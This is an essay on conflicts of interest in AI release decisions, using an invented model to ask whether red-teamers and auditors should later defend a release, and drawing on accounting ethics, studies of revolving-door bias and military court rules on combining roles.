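# Separating the people who test an AI model from the people who defend its release

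## Who tests, who argues for release and who decides

Before an AI developer releases a new model, some of its staff test or attack it. Others write the case that releasing it is acceptable and argue that case to executives, regulators and the public, and a few people decide whether to release it. These jobs conflict with each other, yet in a small safety department one person can easily do two of them on the same model, or do one this month and another the next. Whether someone who tested a model should later be free to defend its release is a question about conflicts of interest, and courts, audit firms and armed forces have each had to answer a version of it.

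### One model on its way to release

Take an invented model, Heron, at an invented company. Training has just finished, and the company wants to sell access in eight weeks.

Capability testers go first, measuring what Heron can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice work with a dangerous pathogen. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual order of work. Internal teams first check whether the model crosses a threshold for severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, then evaluates whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

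The red team attacks those safeguards. Its members act as an adversary would, trying one approach after another to get Heron to do what its makers forbade. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, found the boundary between red-teaming and capability testing unclear, and many people use the two terms interchangeably. They are still worth distinguishing by aim, because capability testers measure how much the model can do, while red-teamers check whether its safeguards hold.

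CSET also stressed that a red team can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none. Suppose Heron's red team gets through eleven times, the engineers patch the holes, and a second round of attacks fails. The company now has a record of failed attacks by certain people under certain conditions. Someone still has to argue from that record that the model can be released, which is a separate job from testing it.

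An internal auditor checks whether the company did what it committed to do, and does not attack the model or its safeguards. For example, she finds out whether the monitoring runs, whether the testers had the final version of Heron or an earlier one, and whether anyone closed the eleven holes. Outsiders may do any of these jobs too. Some of them, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. All these people are *assessors*, which means anyone who tests, attacks, audits or reviews a model or its safeguards, whoever employs them.

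The next role is the author of the *risk report*, the developer's written account of a model's dangers and of why it judges them acceptable. The report contains both evidence and a verdict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires it to set out test results and safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Under that policy, the same internal experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. At Heron's developer, the report goes to an executive, the *decision-maker*, who approves, delays or refuses the release. The board may hold a veto, or may only hear of the decision afterwards. A spokesperson then explains the decision to everyone else.

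At the end of September 2026, six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the US president that covers some of these roles (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. Heron's auditor and board fit the last two layers, but the person who argues for Heron's release belongs to none of the four. Business Standard also notes an older worry that a developer can be both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. A single employee can also hold both roles.

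### What counts as defending a release

A *release defender* is anyone who writes or argues the case that a model may be released, whoever the audience is. The press officer is the obvious example but probably the least important. The author of a risk report is also a defender if the report concludes in favour of release. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers who trace a developer's reasoning from test results to the release decision, look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and go back and forth with the developer over what they find. The employee who answers such reviewers' objections is a defender too.

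Somebody also has to speak for a developer in talks with officials. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. If Heron is later involved in a serious accident, somebody may have to explain the release decision under oath, years after most of the team has left.

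Reporting a finding differs from defending a release, though the two can sound alike. The same confusion can arise at a trial, so the official comment in the lawyers' professional conduct rules published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes warns against one person serving as both advocate and witness. A witness speaks from personal knowledge, while an advocate explains and comments on evidence that others gave. When one person does both, listeners may not know whether to take a statement as proof or as analysis of the proof.

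If Heron's red-team leader tells a regulator that the safeguards held, she may mean that her team attacked them for three weeks and failed, or that she has read everybody's results and thinks the company is right. The regulator can check the first claim by asking for the logs. The second is an opinion, and her employer has an interest in it. An assessor becomes a release defender when she argues for the company's conclusion. Telling a regulator what she did and found does not make her one, even when the findings suit the company. This distinction will be hard to maintain in a live meeting, because the regulator may naturally ask "would you release it, then?" and her answer would go beyond reporting her findings.

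Defending a release is legitimate work. IESBA (2025), the international board that writes an ethics code for accountants, lets accountants promote their employer's position as long as their statements are neither false nor misleading, and adds that doing so usually creates no threat to their objectivity. The difficulty arises when the person defending a release also has another job, such as testing the model.

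### The four moves

People can move between these roles in several directions, and the harm depends on the direction.

| Move | Example on Heron | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor to release defender | The red-team leader writes the risk report's chapter on safeguards | She treats the attacks her team thought of as if they were all the attacks there are |
| Release defender to assessor | The report's author joins the group that retests Heron after an incident | He goes easy on a flaw that he once told a regulator did not matter |
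| Assessor to decision-maker | The head of capability testing becomes the executive who approves releases | He takes his own tests as settled, and nobody senior questions them |
| Assessor to employee of the company assessed | An outside tester takes a job with Heron's developer | She softens her last report while she waits for the offer |

The tester with the job offer does the harm before she changes roles. Similarly, if the red-team leader knows in March that she will have to defend Heron in May, she has a reason to write up her March findings in a way that won't make that defense harder. A rule that covers only what people do after changing roles would prevent neither case unless both people knew about it in advance and stopped expecting to move.

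A person can also switch roles more than once. Whoever tests Heron and then defends it may well be the natural choice to test its successor, and she would start that work having argued in public that the previous safeguards were good enough. Whether a conflict rule bars her depends on what lawyers call the *matter*, the unit to which the rule applies, such as one court case, one audit or one model release. If Heron and its successor are separate matters, a rule that applies only within a matter would let her test the successor. Models are usually harder to separate than court cases because they get updates, share safeguards with related models and sometimes share a risk report, so a developer would have to decide for itself where one matter ends and the next begins.

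### Self-review and advocacy

Accounting has names for two of the harms in the table. One is the *self-review threat*, which IESBA defines as the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier judgments or work that they now rely on. IESBA's example is an accountant who does the feasibility study for buying another business and then decides how the accounts should treat the purchase. On Heron, the tester who designed the pathogen test would be in the same position if she later wrote the risk report and said in it that the test was good.

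An *advocacy threat* is the risk that people promote a client's or employer's position so far that they lose their objectivity. IESBA gives the example of a company accountant who has the opportunity to manipulate information in a prospectus to obtain favourable financing. An example on Heron would be a spokesperson who has told journalists for six months that the model is safe and then joins the inquiry into whether it was.

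IESBA's definition of self-review covers earlier work by the accountant or by anyone else in the same firm or employing organisation. On that reading, Heron's developer does not eliminate the self-review threat by handing the risk report to a colleague. The handover does remove the most personal form of the threat, in which an author would have to admit her own mistake. How much of the threat remains is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle.

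The code's other three categories of threat are self-interest, familiarity with the people under review, and intimidation. A red-teamer who owns shares in the company faces a self-interest threat whichever role she holds, and one who fears being fired for a bad finding faces an intimidation threat even if she never defends a release. Rules about changing roles do little about either threat. IESBA prescribes the same procedure for all five threats. The accountant identifies the threat and judges whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find it acceptable. If not, she removes its cause, applies safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or gives up the work.

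### The tools

*Disqualification* is a rule that bars someone who has held one role in a matter from holding a certain other role in it. Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code is a clear example of such a rule for people who move from assessor to decision-maker. A federal judge must leave a case in which he earlier served as a lawyer in private practice. A judge who comes from government service must leave if he took part in the proceeding as counsel, adviser or material witness, or expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case. The parties cannot waive these grounds. They can waive only the vaguer ground that someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, and only after full disclosure on the record. If the same rule applied to Heron, an executive who had helped test the model could not approve its release, even if everyone agreed to let him.

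*Recusal* is stepping aside from one matter because of a conflict while keeping one's post. In an opinion on FindLaw, a federal judge considers a recusal request from Bahlul, a Guantanamo detainee under a life sentence, who objected to the judge's work on other Guantanamo litigation at the Department of Justice between 2001 and 2009. The request shows why the scope of a matter is important, because the statute refers to "the particular case in controversy" and Bahlul was pointing largely to related cases. A member of Heron's board who had advised the red team would recuse himself by leaving the room for the Heron vote and coming back for the budget.

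A *screen* keeps a person with a conflict of interest away from a matter and its files so that colleagues may still work on it. The California Lawyers Association (2023) quotes the definition that binds lawyers in California: isolation from any participation in the matter, with procedures that protect confidential information and stop others in the firm from communicating with the isolated lawyer about it. Drawing on court decisions, the State Bar of Wisconsin says a firm must put the screen up as soon as the need arises and clearly tell everyone, including support staff, not to discuss the case across it. At Heron's developer, a screened tester would lose access to the drafts of the risk report and to the channel where its writers talk. The comparison is imperfect because a law firm's screen exists largely to protect confidential information, whereas the people writing a risk report need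 to know everything the tester found.

A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time a person must wait before moving from one role or employer to another. Heron's developer might, for instance, make its red-teamers wait a year before joining the group that writes risk reports. A cooling-off period especially suits the outside tester with the job offer, because an offer she cannot take up for a year is worth less to her while she is still writing.

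*Disclosure* is the lightest measure. IESBA says it is generally necessary to tell the affected parties about a conflict and how it was handled, and to get their consent to proceed with safeguards in place. On Heron, the risk report could list which of its authors had also tested the model. This would take almost no effort, but it would not reduce the conflict. Readers would have to decide for themselves how much to discount the report, which a specialist regulator may be able to do but a newspaper reader probably cannot.

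### Independent teams and incompatible roles

Discussions of AI testing often confuse a team's independence with the incompatibility of roles. Independence concerns whom the team answers to, including who sets its budget, who can dismiss its head and who can change its findings. Incompatibility concerns which roles one person may hold one after another.

A company can have an independent red team without an incompatibility rule, which bars testers from defending a release, or the rule without the independence. Suppose Heron's red team reports straight to the board and the head of product cannot change its budget. The team is independent by most standards, but its leader could still defend the release in public the following Monday. Now suppose instead that the red team answers to the head of product, who can cut it at will, but nobody who has served on it may ever write a risk report. That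 company has an incompatibility rule but a weak red team. An auditor needs an organisation chart to check the team's independence, and a list of names and dates for each release to check that the rule was followed.

IESBA further divides independence into independence of mind and independence in appearance. A person has independence of mind when outside influences do not compromise their conclusions, and independence in appearance when they avoid circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think their conclusions had been compromised. An incompatibility rule mostly protects independence in appearance, because outsiders can check a list of names but cannot inspect a red-teamer's state of mind. It may also protect independence of mind if it removes a reason to slant the findings.

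Writing about AI has so far paid more attention to teams than to individual testers. In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) argued that outsiders cannot judge a red team's findings without knowing who was on the team, why the company chose them and what their incentives were. They warned that red-teaming could otherwise become a rubber stamp for industry's products. Their proposed disclosures include the team's composition, incentives, expertise and resources. The job a red-teamer expects to do next belongs under incentives, but is easy to overlook because it isn't visible during the test.

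### The best witness

The argument for letting people move between these roles is that they bring their knowledge with them. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts internal teams' deep knowledge of their systems with outsiders' methodological independence and fresh perspective, and there is a similar contrast within a company. Heron's red-team leader knows which failed attacks came close and which patch the engineers wrote in a hurry, little of which would appear in a summary table. If the company keeps her away from the risk report, someone who knows less will write it and may overstate the safeguards out of ignorance. A reviewer with a hard question about the eleventh hole would also much rather ask her than ask the policy department.

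The tester is also the most persuasive person the company has. A regulator will discount what the company's lawyer says about Heron, because a lawyer's job is to defend the company. It is much harder to discount a tester who says "I spent three weeks trying to break it and I couldn't," because listeners assume she had no stake in the answer. She does have a stake once the company can count on her to say it. She still knows the model as well as before, but the regulator has less reason to trust the conclusions she draws from that knowledge, and may not know that anything has changed.

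## Whether separation is worth its cost: what studies of switching sides show

If Heron's developer bars its red-team leader from defending the model, the defense loses the person who knows most about the safeguards. That loss is worth accepting only if changing sides distorts people's judgment enough to matter and they can't correct the distortion by trying. Researchers have looked for this distortion in bargainers, auditors, forensic psychologists, credit analysts and patent examiners. None of the studies below involved an AI developer, so how far they apply to Heron depends on how closely each setting resembles one of the four moves.

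### Knowing your side before you read the file

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. All participants read the same case file, but some learned which side they would argue before reading it and others only afterwards. Those who learned their side first expected a judge's ruling to be more favorable to them, and they failed to settle more often.

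Both groups ended up with the same documents and the same job, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this experiment and related ones and concluded that the bias arises because people who already have a side give more weight to information that helps it. The review also covers a field study that found the bias outside the laboratory, in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

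This is the closest experimental match to the red-team leader who knows in March that she will have to defend Heron in May, and who reads her team's logs as a future advocate. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy: withhold the name of the model's defender until testing has finished. That probably won't work in a department of twelve people, where everyone can guess. A standing rule that testers never defend the model is a more reliable way to keep them from expecting to do so.

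Unlike bargainers, who are expected to favour their own side, professional assessors promise to be impartial. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether they keep that promise. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard risk-assessment instruments, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains why the deception was necessary. Lawyers in real cases look for experts who already lean their way, so a difference between the two sides' experts in court would be weak evidence that being hired by one side had biased them.

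Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest effect size was 0.85, measured as the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size puts the average prosecution expert above about four fifths of the defence experts. The researchers later sent participants their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see themselves as the biased ones.

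Nobody in this experiment changed roles. The scores shifted just because participants believed that one side had hired them, which casts doubt on whether an incompatibility rule would produce neutral testers. Everyone on Heron's red team works for Heron's developer, whether or not they will ever write a risk report. The effect might even help if red-teamers think of themselves as working for the attacker, since it would then push them to find weaknesses. Whether they think that way probably depends on who praises them for what, and a rule about their next job only partly affects that.

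### Advocates asked to be neutral

There is better experimental evidence on the opposite order, in which someone argues a position first and judges it later. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this order and on the related problem of auditors who work for the company they audit.

Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference.

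An eight-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was only a sentence or so on a questionnaire, with no client or fee at stake. The participants also had reason to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures printed for that test are inconsistent, though, because an F statistic of 4.07 with that many participants should give a p-value of about 0.046, and the paper prints 0.081.

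The second experiment made people switch sides. Moore and his coauthors recruited 112 members of the public and divided them into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company for sale. The agents first gave public advice to their own side. Each agent then estimated the company's value in writing, for only the experimenters to see. The experimenters told the agents to be as impartial as possible and offered to pay them for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of finance and accounting professors. The professors valued the company at $14 million. The private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' agents and $9.8 million among the buyers' agents.

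The agents still disagreed by nearly $8 million, even though they were no longer advocates and had a financial incentive to be neutral. They knew their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third experiment, which used the same setup with fixed pay, 57 percent of agents bet that their private figure was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25 percent were right.

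This evidence weakens a common defence of letting one person hold two roles, which is that she knows about the conflict and will allow for it. If the report's author joins the group retesting Heron after an incident, he may sincerely try to forget what he told the regulator. This evidence suggests he would correct for only some of his bias while feeling that he had corrected for all of it.

Moore and colleagues also varied possible causes of the bias. Some agents got a flat fee, some a share of their side's result, and some the chance of future business from their side. These incentives did not significantly change agents' private estimates, and neither did whether agents had chatted with their principals, sat next to them without talking, or never met them. But the experiments were too small to show that money and friendship are harmless. Each had 56 agents spread over six conditions, or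 about nine per condition, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The average bias was $1.4 million among agents who never met their principals and $3.5 million among the others, and a larger sample might have confirmed this difference. If the difference is real, it would be a small argument for keeping Heron's testers and its risk-report writers in separate rooms.

Another limit is that the roles in the second and third experiments were fictitious, and nobody risked a lawsuit or a professional ban for a biased answer. Moore and colleagues also concede that the agents may have kept their private figures in line with their public ones simply to be consistent. The distinction hardly matters for a company, because a release defender who later protects her public statements out of consistency assesses the model as poorly as one who has come to believe them.

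### Favours for the next employer

Economists have studied how real careers affect people's judgment, which laboratory experiments can't show, by matching assessors' decisions to the jobs they took later. The best data come from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether inventors get patents. Many examiners leave for better-paid work at the law firms that file the applications.

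Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners can't choose easy applications from firms they like. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, when the average grant rate was 63 percent. The lower figures come from comparing how each examiner treated her future employer with how she treated other firms, so they can't be explained by departing examiners being generous to everyone.

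Two results make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from examiners joining firms whose applications they had honestly admired. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, raising those firms' grant rates by 6.2 to 11 percent, perhaps to keep several possible employers happy. And the favouritism was greater when the job market was stronger, which should not affect an examiner's honest opinion of a law firm. It averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points in years of strong growth.

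The favoured patents were also worse by the usual proxy for quality, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often. Examiners were also more lenient about wording. During a normal examination, the shortest independent claim, which helps define what the patent covers, grows by about 65 words as the examiner insists on qualifications. When the applicant's law firm was the examiner's future employer, the claim grew by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. This result may be the most relevant to AI testing. An outside tester of a model like Heron will have to decide whether to call a hole "serious" or "limited," and whether to insist on a sentence that the developer would like to cut. She will seldom have to decide whether the model passes or fails.

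The study is a working paper, revised in July 2024, that has not been peer reviewed. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply any explicit deal. An examiner may just avoid annoying people she will soon ask for a job.

Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, and those ratings became less informative. The inflation was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary. Unlike the patent examiners, these analysts did not inflate the ratings of the other firms they covered.

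Zhang studied stock analysts who moved from brokers, where they publish recommendations, to investment funds that own the stocks. She told IR Magazine, in *Sell-side analysts positive on buy-side holdings in year before career transition* (2021), that their favouritism toward those stocks appeared only in the year before the move. It was weaker among analysts who had taken more than six months off between the two jobs, and she reads those breaks as a sign that the move was not planned. This is some support for the reasoning behind cooling-off laws in auditing and public office. But these analysts took their breaks by choice or by accident. If everyone had to wait six months, people who were planning a move would wait too, and they might be just as lenient beforehand as they are now.

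### Showing skill to the next employer

The evidence so far suggests that the prospect of a job with the company they assess makes assessors more lenient. The opposite theory is that employers hire assessors for their ability, so those who hope to be hired work harder and judge more strictly. Both theories are plausible because they make different assumptions about why employers hire assessors. An assessor who hopes to be hired has reason to be lenient towards that employer if it rewards favours, and visibly accurate towards everyone if it rewards skill.

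Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, are the usual example of the second theory. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that the private law firms that defend companies against the commission hire its harsher prosecutors, which makes sense because clients want lawyers who know how to win such cases. But the result was not specific to particular defendants, so it offers little evidence of whether a prosecutor goes easy on the one firm she hopes to join. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024), a working paper on the careers of senior regulators, likewise suggests that regulators who want private jobs build a reputation for competence through active enforcement.

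*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) is the most useful study here because it finds both effects in the same people. Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and the 24,406 ratings they gave to complex securities between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27 percent later joined prestigious investment banks that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13 percent joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated. A separate team at Moody's made all later corrections to ratings, so Kempf had a measure of accuracy that the original analyst could not directly influence.

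An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than her peers was 78 percent (5.5 percentage points) more likely to move to one of these banks. Banks may simply recognise talent, so Kempf also tested whether the same analyst's work changed when her chances of being hired changed for outside reasons, such as a jump in the banks' demand for staff. When those chances rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent. This large effect is the best available estimate of what an employer could lose by closing off its assessors' careers.

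But optimism about one bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank. ProMarket's coverage of an earlier version of the research adds that in their last year, analysts became less accurate on the securities of the bank they were about to join. The patent data show a similar pattern. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except where the applicant was a future or likely employer. The two theories are compatible, since an ambitious assessor can impress the market in general while treating one firm leniently.

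Kempf concludes that a narrow ban, covering only moves to a company the analyst has recently rated, would do less harm than a broad one. Whether a narrow ban is enough depends on which companies receive favours. If analysts favour only the company that eventually hires them, as Cornaggia and colleagues found, a narrow ban removes most of the incentive. If assessors favour every firm that might make an offer, as in the patent office, one who can't join the company she tested this year can still be lenient towards it in the hope of a job there next year, or towards similar companies. I expect frontier AI to resemble the patent office more than Moody's, because only a handful of developers hire people with these skills and the jobs are much alike.

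Testers have a harder time showing their skill, however. Ratings and their corrections are public, but most of what a tester finds in Heron stays confidential, so the developer may be the only potential employer who sees how good she is.

How a tester tries to impress the developer also depends on the job she wants. She has every reason to pull off an impressive break-in if she hopes to join its security team, but may prefer to look reasonable if she hopes to write its risk reports.

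Some people would apparently rather forgo a raise than accept limits on where they can work next. In the United States, federal restrictions on later employment apply only to staff whose base salary exceeds a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, found that federal employees' salaries bunched just below that threshold in payroll data covering 23 million employees. If Heron's developer applied its rule only to senior testers, a few good testers would probably turn down promotion.

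The red team's objections to the rule would deserve a hearing and some scepticism. Loewenstein, one of the economists behind the bargaining experiments, began researching such objections after staff at a hospital opposed its new conflict-of-interest policy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he and his colleagues found that professionals are biased when they judge such policies for their own field. The red team can describe the rule's drawbacks better than anyone, but it shouldn't be the only group to weigh them.

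### Disclosure and devil's advocates

A developer might hope to avoid these drawbacks by letting the red-team leader write her chapter and disclosing that she did.

Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a natural test from India, where regulators began requiring rating agencies in 2010 to disclose whether they sold other services to the companies they rated. Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same debt. Agencies that sold other services to the issuer rated its debt 0.3 notches higher, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A- to A. Issuers that bought such services also defaulted more often within each broad rating category, so the higher ratings did not reflect better knowledge. The bias persisted even though agencies had to disclose these services. Disclosure may have reduced it, but the data can't show how large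 it would have been otherwise.

Money and Banking still favours disclosure for rating agencies, because investors can usually compare several ratings of one bond and give less weight to a suspect one. It argues that the case for strict separation is stronger in auditing, where each company has a single auditor. A risk report is more like an audit, because Heron will have only one and most readers will have nothing to compare it with.

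Disclosure can also backfire. In the best-known experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar and earned more when those people guessed too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that advisers feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given a warning. It is uncertain whether a signed risk report would have this effect, since its author, unlike the advisers, has a reputation to protect.

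Another light measure is to let the tester defend the release and assign a colleague to argue against her. Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on such devil's advocates and found that they led to better decisions than an expert's advice alone. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted their groups to think more widely, while assigned critics tended to leave the others more attached to their original view. An assigned critic is therefore better than none, but a poor substitute for someone who believes the objection.

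For Heron, this is a reason for separation that has little to do with bias. The people who broke the safeguards eleven times are the most likely to have sincere doubts about them. If one of them has to write the case for release, the company gains a well-informed advocate but loses its best dissenter, and assigning a colleague to argue against release won't fully replace her.

### How well the evidence fits each move

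The evidence is strongest for assessors who go on to work for the company they assessed. The patent, rating and brokerage studies all used real decisions that professionals made about organisations they later joined. Their results differ on the size of the effect and how far it spreads, but agree on its direction. An outside tester with an offer from Heron's developer is in much the same position as a patent examiner who hopes to join a law firm, except that the tester's work is secret.

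The evidence on release defenders who become assessors is direct but artificial, because Moore and colleagues' agents made exactly this switch, but within one session and with little at stake. Field evidence on people who move from industry into regulation suggests that the bias may not last. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research in which regulators favoured their former employers, but less so over time. This would support a waiting period rather than a permanent bar for Heron's report author.

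No study here followed people who tested something and then had to argue for it, so the evidence on moving from assessor to release defender is only by analogy. The motorcycle case suggests that expecting to argue a side influences how people read evidence, and the job studies suggest that expectations about the future influence what assessors write down. Together they make a fairly good case that the red-team leader's March findings would suffer if she expected to defend Heron in May, but they don't show that her May report would be worse than a colleague's.

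None of these studies covers an assessor who becomes the decision-maker. An executive who approves a model based on his own tests may be overconfident in them, but the case for barring him has to rest on something other than measurement. Courts have barred judges from similar dual roles without first measuring how much the overlap affects their decisions.

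## Deciding which roles may not be combined: courts, courts-martial and agencies

Legislatures and courts mostly wrote their rules on changing roles by reasoning from each role's purpose, without data on how such changes affect judgment. Some rules protect a client's secrets or a lawyer's loyalty to the client, some protect the decision-maker's open mind, and some protect public confidence in the result. The interest a rule protects usually determines whether anyone can waive it, because a client can waive protection of his own secrets but can't consent on the public's behalf.

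### One case, one side

Courts-martial, the criminal courts of the US armed forces, have one of the most compact rules on combining roles, Article 27(a)(2) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Art. 27. Detail of trial counsel and defense counsel*, is two sentences long.

The first sentence covers people who have been neutral in a case: the preliminary hearing officer, who reviews the charges before trial; the members of the court, who act as its jury; and any judge or magistrate. None of them may later prosecute the same case, and they may defend the accused only if he expressly asks for them. The second sentence bars anyone who has acted for the prosecution or the defence from later acting for the other side in that case, with no exception for consent.

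A hearing officer who becomes a prosecutor could use against the accused what he learned while trusted to be impartial. If he becomes defence counsel instead, most of the risk falls on the accused, who can therefore accept it. It is worse than either for a defence lawyer to join the prosecution, because he brings his client's secrets with him.

The military judge enforces the rule. Under the 1984 edition of the Manual for Courts-Martial, the President's rules of procedure, a judge who thinks a lawyer may be disqualified decides the question and takes "appropriate action". The previous edition required the immediate removal of a defence counsel who had earlier acted for the prosecution. The U.S. Air Force Court of Military Review noted in *United States v. Sparks* (1988) that the drafters of the 1984 edition thought the parties could waive some disqualifications but not others.

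Article 27 applies to each person only within a single case, so the same lawyer may prosecute one soldier this year and defend another the next. The Air Force plans for such changes with a career programme that moves selected lawyers through successive posts, in which they represent the government, represent individuals or serve as judges (Department of the Air Force, 2025).

Congress first barred investigating officers from prosecuting in 1948. *United States v. Strother* (2005), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, traces the bar to a concern about the investigation itself. The sponsors wanted to keep anyone with "the attitude of a prosecutor" out of the investigating officer's job. The 1949 manual therefore also forbade commanders to appoint an investigating officer whom they expected to join the prosecution or the defence later. Restricting the officer's later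 role protected the quality of the investigation, and a similar restriction on Heron's red-team leader would protect the quality of the testing.

### What counts as having acted

A rule about people who have "acted for" a side needs a test of what counts as acting, because in a small legal office nearly everyone has heard something about nearly every case.

In *United States v. Willis* (1973), the accused argued before the U.S. Court of Military Appeals that defence counsel, Captain Motley, had already acted for the prosecution. Motley had belonged to the legal office, and military investigators had discussed the case with him on the day of the offences. The only evidence of the discussion was an entry on a standard form with Motley's name and a date, and the court held that the entry showed only a consultation. A legal officer may advise investigators, prosecutors and even the accused without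 joining any of them. But if he becomes "so deeply and personally involved" that he turns from adviser into participant, he may not then take on an inconsistent role.

In Strother, the lawyer had done much more. Major Flexer, the legal adviser to a Marine command, discussed a dormant case with his commander, interviewed people, and looked for an officer to run a new inquiry. He advised that officer on investigative options, then presented the government's side at the pretrial hearing and prosecuted Corporal Strother at trial. The defence argued that he had been an investigator and so could not prosecute.

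The court disagreed. It read "investigating officer" to mean the officer whom the law required to conduct an impartial inquiry before trial. Flexer had never held that job, and nobody had relied on him to be neutral. The constitutional argument failed because prosecutors are advocates and need not be as detached as judges. The defence had pointed out that this was Flexer's first big case for the command and that his performance would probably go on his record, but the court answered that every prosecutor faces such pressures.

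The two decisions are not fully consistent. Willis had read "investigating officer" to include people who do police-type investigation, but Strother limited the term to the impartial officer. Congress has since come closer to Strother's reading. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, the statute has used "preliminary hearing officer" instead of "investigating officer" since 2019.

Under this approach, the capacity in which a person learned about a case matters more than how much she knows about it. Someone who only advised may take another role, and someone who openly took a side may keep working for that side. The bar applies to a person who promised neutrality and then took a side. Heron's red-teamers fit that description only if the company has promised somebody that their findings are impartial. The analogy with a hearing officer is much weaker if the company presents them as the developer's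 own engineers checking their own work.

In *United States v. Coleman*, the U.S. Court of Military Appeals reversed a soldier's conviction because official orders still named his defense lawyer as a prosecutor. The 1969 manual presumed that a lawyer assigned to one side had acted for it unless evidence showed otherwise. The court later explained in *United States v. Phillips* that the irregularity's potential for abuse was enough by itself to justify reversal. A developer that keeps careful lists of who worked on what may therefore disqualify a few people who did nothing wrong. Without such lists, it would have to reconstruct everyone's involvement from memory, which is much harder to check.

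### Separate chains of command

Article 27 does not bar a defence lawyer and a prosecutor from having the same boss, and for decades they normally did. Freeborn writes in *ADC ensures fair representation for accused* that one officer, usually the senior lawyer on the base, used to endorse the performance reports of both sides' lawyers. The Air Force gave its defenders a separate chain of command in 1974.

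The Army followed in 1980, after a two-year test. MacLaren (2008) recalls in *U.S. Army Trial Defense Service protects Soldiers* that soldiers had distrusted defenders who worked beside the prosecutors and wore the same unit patches. According to *TDS*, a history of the service, the change meant that other defence lawyers supervised and rated the defenders instead of local officials. Article 37(b), in the text printed by GovInfo, also bars anyone subject to military law from giving a lawyer a lower rating for zealously representing someone at a court-martial.

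The two sides are still financially connected. According to the Air Force's 2025 account, seven officials in its defence division can now approve expert witnesses for the defence, but the commander responsible for the case pays for those witnesses. A civilian hiring freeze also kept the division from filling its defence investigator post in Japan.

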